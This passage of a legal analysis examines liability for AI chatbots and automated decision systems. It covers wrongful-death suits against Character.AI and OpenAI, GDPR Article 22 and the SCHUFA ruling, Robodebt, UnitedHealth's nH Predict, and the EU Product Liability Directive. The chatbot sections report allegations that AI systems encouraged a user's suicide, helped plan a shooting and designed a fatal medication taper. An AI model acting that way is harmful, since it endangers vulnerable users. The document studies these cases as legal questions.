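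The free-speech group FIRE called this analysis "cursory" in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* It urged the judge to let a higher court review the question at once, because uncertainty could discourage expression. The criticism has some force, since users read meaningful sentences regardless of what produced them. But treating the output as speech would not necessarily defeat every claim. American law allows some suits over careless false statements, and a rule requiring an age check restricts speech less directly than a rule against particular answers.

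Platform immunity is a separate defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Conway did not discuss it in the order. The defence seems a poor fit for chatbots because the company's own model writes the answers, although Character.AI users can supply characters' names and descriptions.

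The defence has not always worked even for social media companies, which do publish other people's posts. In November 2025 a California judge refused to let the companies use it to block claims that their platforms had harmed young users, and sent three cases to trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025).

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in one of several wrongful-death cases against the company. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT is defective under the consumer-expectations test, which would let them win without proving that OpenAI was careless.

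OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Raine had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT also repeatedly refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm.

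The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took a precaution. But they could also help the family, because the system responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, which gave OpenAI a way to recognise that this user was at risk. Tesla faced a similar problem in *Benavides* because it had logged the driver's strikeouts.

Causation may be harder for the family to prove. Courts traditionally held, with some exceptions, that suicide was a person's own act and broke the causal link to anyone else's carelessness. A history of suicidal thoughts does not excuse a company that makes matters worse, but it does make it harder to prove that the person would otherwise have lived. This difficulty will vary by case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, states that he had no history of mental health problems before he used ChatGPT.

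On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy (2026) coordinated the Raines' suit with others against OpenAI, despite the family's opposition. He also paused the cases until they had a trial judge. The number of suits has grown quickly since. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers in July expected about two dozen suits to become at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years.

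By 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. European Union legislation treats software as a product. In California, the classification will affect how much the families have to prove, but they could still sue for negligence if ChatGPT were ruled a service.

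### Other rulings in 2026

Two April 2026 rulings against OpenAI did not address whether the company had been careless. In one, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, because related state cases would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

In the other, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked while his former girlfriend's suit continued. OpenAI had already suspended the account, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such an order protects someone from a possible danger before a court decides who is at fault.

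Foreseeability is harder to establish when a user attacks someone else. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Conway's broad approach to duty might help the plaintiffs, since this case is also in a Florida federal court, but another trial judge does not have to follow it.

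### What reasonable care might require

The Habib family complains that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Whether a reasonable company would have done either depends partly on how often its system would be wrong about whether a user is suicidal.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are at serious risk. A detector flags 90% of those 1,000 and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about one alert in 12 would be right. Showing a helpline number to everyone flagged costs almost nothing, and a company would struggle to justify leaving it out. Sending the police to nearly 11,000 homes would be expensive and could hurt people. Ending the conversation, or alerting a parent if the user is a child, falls between these two in expense and risk of harm.

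The balance changes if the same person sets off the detector repeatedly. A false alarm becomes less likely (unless, for example, the user is writing a novel about suicide), so a precaution that would be excessive after one alert may be reasonable after 50. The Hand formula supports stronger measures as evidence of danger accumulates, but it does not specify how many alerts require a company to act.

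Some plaintiffs have looked to statutes for a rule to replace this uncertain standard, an approach called negligence per se. Four of the eight suits described in lawyers' request to coordinate the California cases relied on it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Garcia tried this too, citing a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16. Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the law covered the conversations.

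Suits over medical advice from chatbots raise the question of whose conduct a court should use as the standard of care. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court compared the chatbot's advice with a competent doctor's, the parents would need to show that no competent doctor would have recommended the schedule. If it compared OpenAI with other chatbot companies, the same advice might count as an error that a reasonably careful developer could not have prevented.

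## Automated credit, welfare and health-insurance decisions

Banks use software to refuse loans, welfare agencies use it to demand money back, and insurers use it to help decide when to stop paying for care. These decisions can ruin people financially without injuring anyone, which makes them hard to challenge in negligence. European data protection law gives people a right to human involvement in some decisions, even if they cannot prove that anyone was careless.

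### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A film recommendation would not qualify because its effect on the person is too small.

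An organisation may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

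A human can therefore become involved before or after the decision. If someone reviews the case beforehand, the decision may not be "solely" automated, and Article 22 may not apply at all. Otherwise, the decision is automatic, and a human looks at it only if the person affected objects. The possibility of avoiding Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to add an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends, so it matters a lot what that employee has to do.

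### Why a credit score counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

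A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the answer was yes, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- There must be a decision. The court read this term broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
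- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling.
- The decision must significantly affect the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score played a "determining role".

The court also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank generally could not explain the score either, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

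The judgment made this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The court described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a regulator does not have to wait for a complaint. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

The academic blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision only because of a factual finding about how banks behave. This could make the test hard to apply. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another checks their bank statements and refuses 60. The same SCHUFA score might count as a decision at the first bank but only as advice at the second. The judgment gives no percentage at which a score becomes "determining", and an agency may not know how each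 client uses its scores. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, because careful bank employees would often agree with an accurate score.

### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what people can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

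An expert appointed in Vienna thought the agency should disclose its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

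For example, an agency could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. That would help her correct a wrong date or decide when to apply again. But it would not help her much in judging whether the model treats young people or immigrants unfairly, because that requires comparing many cases.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that further details were trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, according to Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

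### What the reviewer needs

Article 22 does not specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in February 2018, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has given similar advice, adding that reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it.

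The guidelines set no minimum time for a review, but a reviewer needs enough time to consider all the relevant data. Suppose a bank employee reviews 240 automated refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. She could confirm that an applicant's income is below a published limit, but not check whether an unpaid debt belongs to someone else with the same name. She may also have little real power to disagree if she has to justify every loan she approves against the recommendation but no refusals.

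Courts have been willing to question a company's account of how it makes decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reviewed Uber's removal of several drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act thus uses the word "meaningful", which negotiators in Geneva dropped from their drafts on weapons. It does not fully define the phrase, but anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers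 can also specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

The Act also generally allows British organisations to automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The tighter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A lender in London can therefore automate all its ordinary loan decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, which a lender in Berlin must still do.

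### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including ones that only assist a human. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, eligibility for essential public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A bank can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, though that sometimes takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

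Article 14 of the AI Act mainly covers design, requiring providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, which covers use, deployers such as banks and welfare agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when they use a listed system to make or help make decisions about them. The Pentagon's directive similarly separates designing a weapon to allow human judgment from using it with care.

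| | GDPR Article 22 | UK law since the 2025 Act | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | High-risk systems, even if a human decides |
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, except for most uses of sensitive data | Permission with duties on providers and deployers |
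| Who must act | The organisation that makes the decision, which can include a credit agency | The organisation that makes the decision | The provider in designing the system; the deployer in using it |
| When it applies | Since May 2018 | Since February 2026 | From December 2027 for the uses listed above |

The AI Act's duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published amendments postponing them, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. Stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring software, now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI used as a safety component in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay is meant to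 allow time to prepare technical standards. Until the duties apply, loan applicants in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the member states' governments appeared to drop the new structure in their first draft.

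In a later draft from May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the governments, still addressed what makes a decision "necessary" for a contract. Under this draft, a company may automate such a decision even if a human could also take it. This would help lenders considerably, because a human could take almost any lending decision. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October, and the European Parliament is due to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Article 22 remains unchanged until the two sides agree on a new text.

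### How Robodebt created debts

Australia had no equivalent of Article 22 when its government automated the recovery of welfare payments in a scheme known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and compared the average with what the person had reported to the welfare agency.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and received a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the second half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$200. The software would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$400 for each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit,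 or A$5,200 in total, although she owed nothing.

The agency wrote to people about such differences and expected them to prove their earnings, sometimes with years-old payslips. If they could not, it used the average. In November 2019 the government conceded, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment in the later class action, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it.

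### The negligence claim and the settlements

Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz led the class action after the government had twice pursued her for more than A$14,000. One of the claimants' two main arguments was unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had to return money it had no right to take. They did not have to prove carelessness for this, but it would give them little more than their money back and some interest.

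The other argument was negligence, which could in principle also have covered further losses. Breach of duty would probably have been the easier part to prove. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" and thought it should have been obvious that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income. A reasonable agency would surely have tested the averages against some real payslips before sending hundreds of thousands of demands.

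The claimants' harder task was to show that the government owed each of them a duty of care when administering a welfare law. Courts are reluctant to recognise such duties because officials must also protect public money and the law already provides appeals against individual decisions. Also, much of the harm was financial or emotional, and Australian law restricts damages for distress that is not a recognised psychiatric illness. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the government had owed a duty.

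Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021. It was reported as worth A$1.2 billion, but most of this was refunds and cancelled debts. The government distributed about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. At the time, Murphy was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

A Royal Commission later found evidence that the settlement had not taken into account, including legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on averaging. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024 and asked to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires officials to have knowingly or recklessly abused their power. The government then agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS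 News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*.

Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be A$3,800. The Department of Social Services expected payments to begin before the end of the year, according to its *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. This larger settlement came after evidence about what officials knew, so it is a poor guide to what a claim based only on carelessness would have been worth.

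Human review would not necessarily have prevented Robodebt. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using averages for everyone else. An agency reviewer told to use the same averages would have repeated the mistake. A prohibition like Article 22 might have helped more because the government would have needed a law that authorised the automated decisions and contained safeguards. Without such a law, a regulator could have challenged the whole scheme without waiting for individual appeals.

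### nH Predict and the end of care

In the United States, older people can receive their public health insurance, Medicare, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of these plans. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued it in Minnesota over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth.

According to their complaint, nH Predict compared a patient leaving hospital with a database of earlier patients and predicted how long the patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. UnitedHealth allegedly stopped paying around the predicted end date, even when the patient's doctors recommended more care, and pressured employees to stay close to the prediction. One patient, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. The company ended his coverage after less than three weeks of physical therapy, and his family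 paid roughly US$150,000 for his care over the following year.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. Its subsidiary Optum also said that naviHealth is not generative AI, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The distinction makes little difference to the families' argument, because a simple statistical model can also replace a doctor's judgment.

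The complaint put nH Predict's error rate at 90% because patients won more than nine in ten of their appeals. But it also stated that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would mean 200 appeals and about 180 reversals for every 100,000 refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 99,800 refusals may be much lower. Many patients are too ill to appeal, however, so those refusals could still include thousands of mistakes.

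In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaced the state laws they relied on. He allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families are in effect trying to enforce a contractual right to a human decision. Contract law ordinarily compensates financial loss, so their claim avoids that problem. But the right exists only because the company put it in writing, and an insurer could leave it out of future plans.

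The families have since obtained access to much more evidence. In September 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it used nH Predict instead of physicians in the named patients' cases. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents analysing nH Predict, its policies since January 2017, and records of how it evaluated and paid the care coordinators and medical directors. These records could show whether employees had real power to depart from the prediction, which a European regulator would also want to know about a reviewer.

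One way the families want to measure their loss is by how much they overpaid for insurance that did not include what UnitedHealth had promised. By August, the company wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families argued that UnitedHealth had raised this defence too late. The court had not yet decided whether nH Predict had replaced the physicians.

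In the EU, the families could have argued that nH Predict was itself making decisions if the insurer nearly always followed it, as SCHUFA's clients followed its scores. Because the program used health data, the insurer would also have needed explicit consent or a law passed for reasons of substantial public interest. The AI Act might be less useful to the families, because its entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, which may not include deciding when to stop paying for treatment.

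### Where negligence fails

The main obstacle to an ordinary negligence claim is that the loss is purely financial. Courts often refuse to compensate such losses because one careless statement or calculation can affect an unlimited number of people, and because businesses can deal with many of these risks in contracts. Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada customer, avoided this rule because he had relied on the chatbot's answer. A borrower who was refused a loan cannot easily avoid it in the same way, because the bank, not the borrower, relied on the score.

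There are exceptions. In 1994 Britain's highest court let an insurance salesman sue a former employer over a careless reference, although the prospective employer, not the salesman, had relied on it. A refused borrower could argue that a credit score is like a reference, but a court might reply that a credit agency's relationship with the millions of people it scores is not comparable to an employer's with a former employee.

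The United States has a separate law for credit agencies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It requires agencies to follow "reasonable procedures" to make their reports as accurate as possible, and people can sue for financial loss if an agency negligently fails to do so. In return, the Act blocks many ordinary negligence claims over the same reports. The standard is still reasonableness, but the Act itself imposes the duty, which many claimants would otherwise fail to establish.

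When the decision-maker is a government, immunity can also block a claim. The American law that allows negligence suits against the federal government excludes claims over officials' policy choices, as well as those over combat. Australia's government can be sued much like a private person, but courts' reluctance to recognise a duty of care can have almost the same effect as immunity. Private companies that run public programmes may also be protected, as UnitedHealth was when federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims against it.

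The table compares the two routes for each of the people above. The right-hand column assumes that European law applied to all of them.

| Person | Main obstacle to a negligence claim | What European data protection law could offer |
|---|---|---|
| OQ, refused a loan | Financial loss; the bank relied on the score, not OQ | An explanation from SCHUFA, and human intervention if an exception allows the scoring |
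| CK, refused a phone contract | The loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit | An explanation of how her data led to the refusal |
| A Robodebt recipient | No established duty of care; limits on damages for distress | A challenge to the whole scheme, unless a law with safeguards authorised it |
| Gene Lokken | Federal law displaces most state claims | Strict limits on automated decisions that use health data |

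Article 82 of the GDPR also allows compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a violation, but the claimant has to prove actual damage. OQ would not need to show that SCHUFA owed her a duty of care in negligence.

Article 22 gives little protection to people harmed by human carelessness. If a bank employee spends an hour on a loan application and misreads the applicant's salary, the decision is not solely automated. Other parts of the GDPR let the applicant ask the bank to correct the figure, but Article 22 gives her no right to have a second person reconsider the loan. Even when Article 22 applies, the reviewer may consider the whole application, listen to the applicant and still refuse.

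## The European Union's new product liability rules and American proposals

Someone physically injured by faulty software mainly needs compensation, and a right to human review is little use to them. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

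### When and where the directive applies

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December". Neither law would have covered products launched on that day, because the 1985 directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

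A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which the 27 member states had to pass by 9 December. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

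Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). At least four states therefore had their laws ready before the deadline. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

If a member state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek damages from the state for being late.

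### Software and the safety people can expect

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. Its explanatory recitals add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. OpenAI and the families suing it in San Francisco are still arguing over whether software is a product under American law.

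Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Software supplied in exchange for personal data is usually commercial. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and builds apps, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify.

Information is not a product, which could matter a lot for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify, because its answer is information but the software that generates it is a product.

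A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. Courts assess this by what the public at large can expect, not by what the injured person expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. According to the recitals, people can expect a particularly high level of safety from life-sustaining medical devices.

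Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when their concentration lapses. These rules would have weakened Tesla's argument in *Benavides* that the driver, George McGee, had ignored its warnings. But a manufacturer can improve a product without admitting that the old version was defective, because the existence of a better version is not enough to prove a defect.

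When a product keeps learning after it is sold, courts must take the effects into account. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, even if nobody programmed the harmful action.

### Control after the sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, if these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates has that control.

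The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a company that leaves a known security hole open may have to pay if somebody exploits it and a user is hurt. The company is not responsible if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

Manufacturers also have a "development-risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. For software, the relevant period includes the time the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers publish a way to detect a fault two years after the sale, a company that can still update its product may lose the defence from then on.

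Member states can keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and can exclude it for further types of product if they have a good public-interest reason. Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The same undiscoverable fault could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

### A wrong dose from an insulin pump

Suppose Anna, who has diabetes, buys a new insulin pump in Germany in January 2027. Its software calculates each dose. In March 2028 the manufacturer sends a faulty update. If the pump loses its connection to the user's phone at the wrong moment, it loses the record of the dose it has just given and gives it again. One evening Anna receives eight units of insulin twice. Her blood sugar falls dangerously low, she has a seizure, and she spends four days in hospital.

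Anna can sue the manufacturer. If it is based outside the EU, she can also sue the company that imported the pump. She has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The hospital's records prove the damage, but the manufacturer has most of the other evidence, such as the dose logs, the test results and complaints from other users.

She therefore asks the court to order disclosure. She must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and her hospital records and a screenshot of the pump's dose history might do that. The court can order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form she can understand.

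American courts already order this kind of disclosure routinely, as one did against UnitedHealth in the nH Predict case. The requirement is a bigger change in parts of Europe. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than its existing rules, according to Reed Smith. EU member states also differ on what a defendant must produce. Denmark's draft lets courts order defendants to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's does not require new material, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

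The manufacturer argues that Anna entered the dose twice by mistake. The table shows how the directive's presumptions would help her answer this.

| What Anna must establish | Without the presumptions | With the presumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Hospital and pay records | The same |
| Defect | Proof that the update could make the pump repeat a dose | Proof that an obvious malfunction caused the harm, or that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
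| Defect, if the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose | The same proof, without the missing evidence | Nothing more, unless the manufacturer proves that the pump was safe |
| Causation | Proof that the defect caused her seizure | Proof that the pump was defective and that a seizure is typical of this defect |
| Defect or causation, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult | The usual standard of proof | Evidence that the defect or the causal link is likely |

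A repeated dose might count as an obvious malfunction, like the recitals' example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A dose that was 15% too high would be a less obvious malfunction, because the right dose depends on what she had eaten and how active she had been. In that case, she might look for a breach of the EU's rules on medical devices. The AI Act will add more such rules, but not in time for the March 2028 update.

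The difference in the last row of the table could decide the case. Suppose the logs are incomplete and an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that the pump repeated the dose by itself. An American jury could find for Anna on that evidence, because she would only need to show that the pump more likely than not did so. A German court normally must be left with no reasonable doubt, so she might lose. Under the directive, the court must presume the missing link if she has shown that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult.

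The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely". It also allows a court to presume both the defect and the causal link, so a court that considered each separately could find for Anna even if they were probably not both true. For example, if there is a 60% chance that the pump was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the seizure, the chance that both are true is only 36%.

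The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that Anna pressed the button twice. Without such evidence, it has few defences. It cannot argue that the pump was safe when it left the factory, because it controlled the update. The development-risk defence would probably fail too, since engineers know how to test what happens when a connection drops.

The court can reduce Anna's compensation if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring an alarm. But it cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability to her just because somebody else, such as the maker of her phone, also contributed to the harm. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Florida law required Tesla to pay only its 33% share of the victims' losses. Under the EU's rule, McGee's carelessness would not have reduced the compensation Tesla owed the two victims, who had nothing to do with his driving.

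### Losses the directive excludes

Suppose the faulty update also corrupts files on Anna's phone. Her losses might be as follows.

| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital treatment | €9,000 | Yes; if her health insurer paid, it may be able to take over the claim |
| Lost earnings | €12,000 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | €15,000 | Yes, because German law allows it |
| Recovering private photographs | €200 | Yes |
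| Recovering files for her work | €3,000 | No |
| Replacing the pump | €4,000 | No |

The manufacturer would owe €36,200. If the court found Anna 25% responsible because she had ignored an alarm, it could reduce this to €27,150. She might still recover the price of the pump from the shop under her contract.

The directive does not cover financial loss by itself, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It would not have helped Jake Moffatt, who lost money because of an airline's chatbot, or OQ, who was refused a loan because of her credit score. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. The directive compensates only natural persons, so companies cannot claim for their own losses.

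### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that required proof of fault. It would have covered claims against the users of AI systems as well as their makers, for any kind of loss that national law already compensated, which could include financial loss and discrimination. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on it to bring claims.

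The proposal dealt with a specific problem of proof. Suppose a clinic ignores instructions to have a nurse check an AI system's dose recommendations, and an overdose injures a patient. The patient can prove that the clinic was careless and that the wrong dose caused the injury. It is harder to prove that the carelessness led to the wrong dose, because nobody knows what the system would have recommended if the clinic had used it properly. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely, and the clinic could then have tried to disprove it.

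The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. But it would not have created strict liability, so the patient would still have had to show that the clinic was at fault.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

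Members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. The new Product Liability Directive already provides much of that liability, since an AI system that injures a consumer can be a defective product. But she also wants a law that covers the testing and development of AI.

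Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has likewise said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents.

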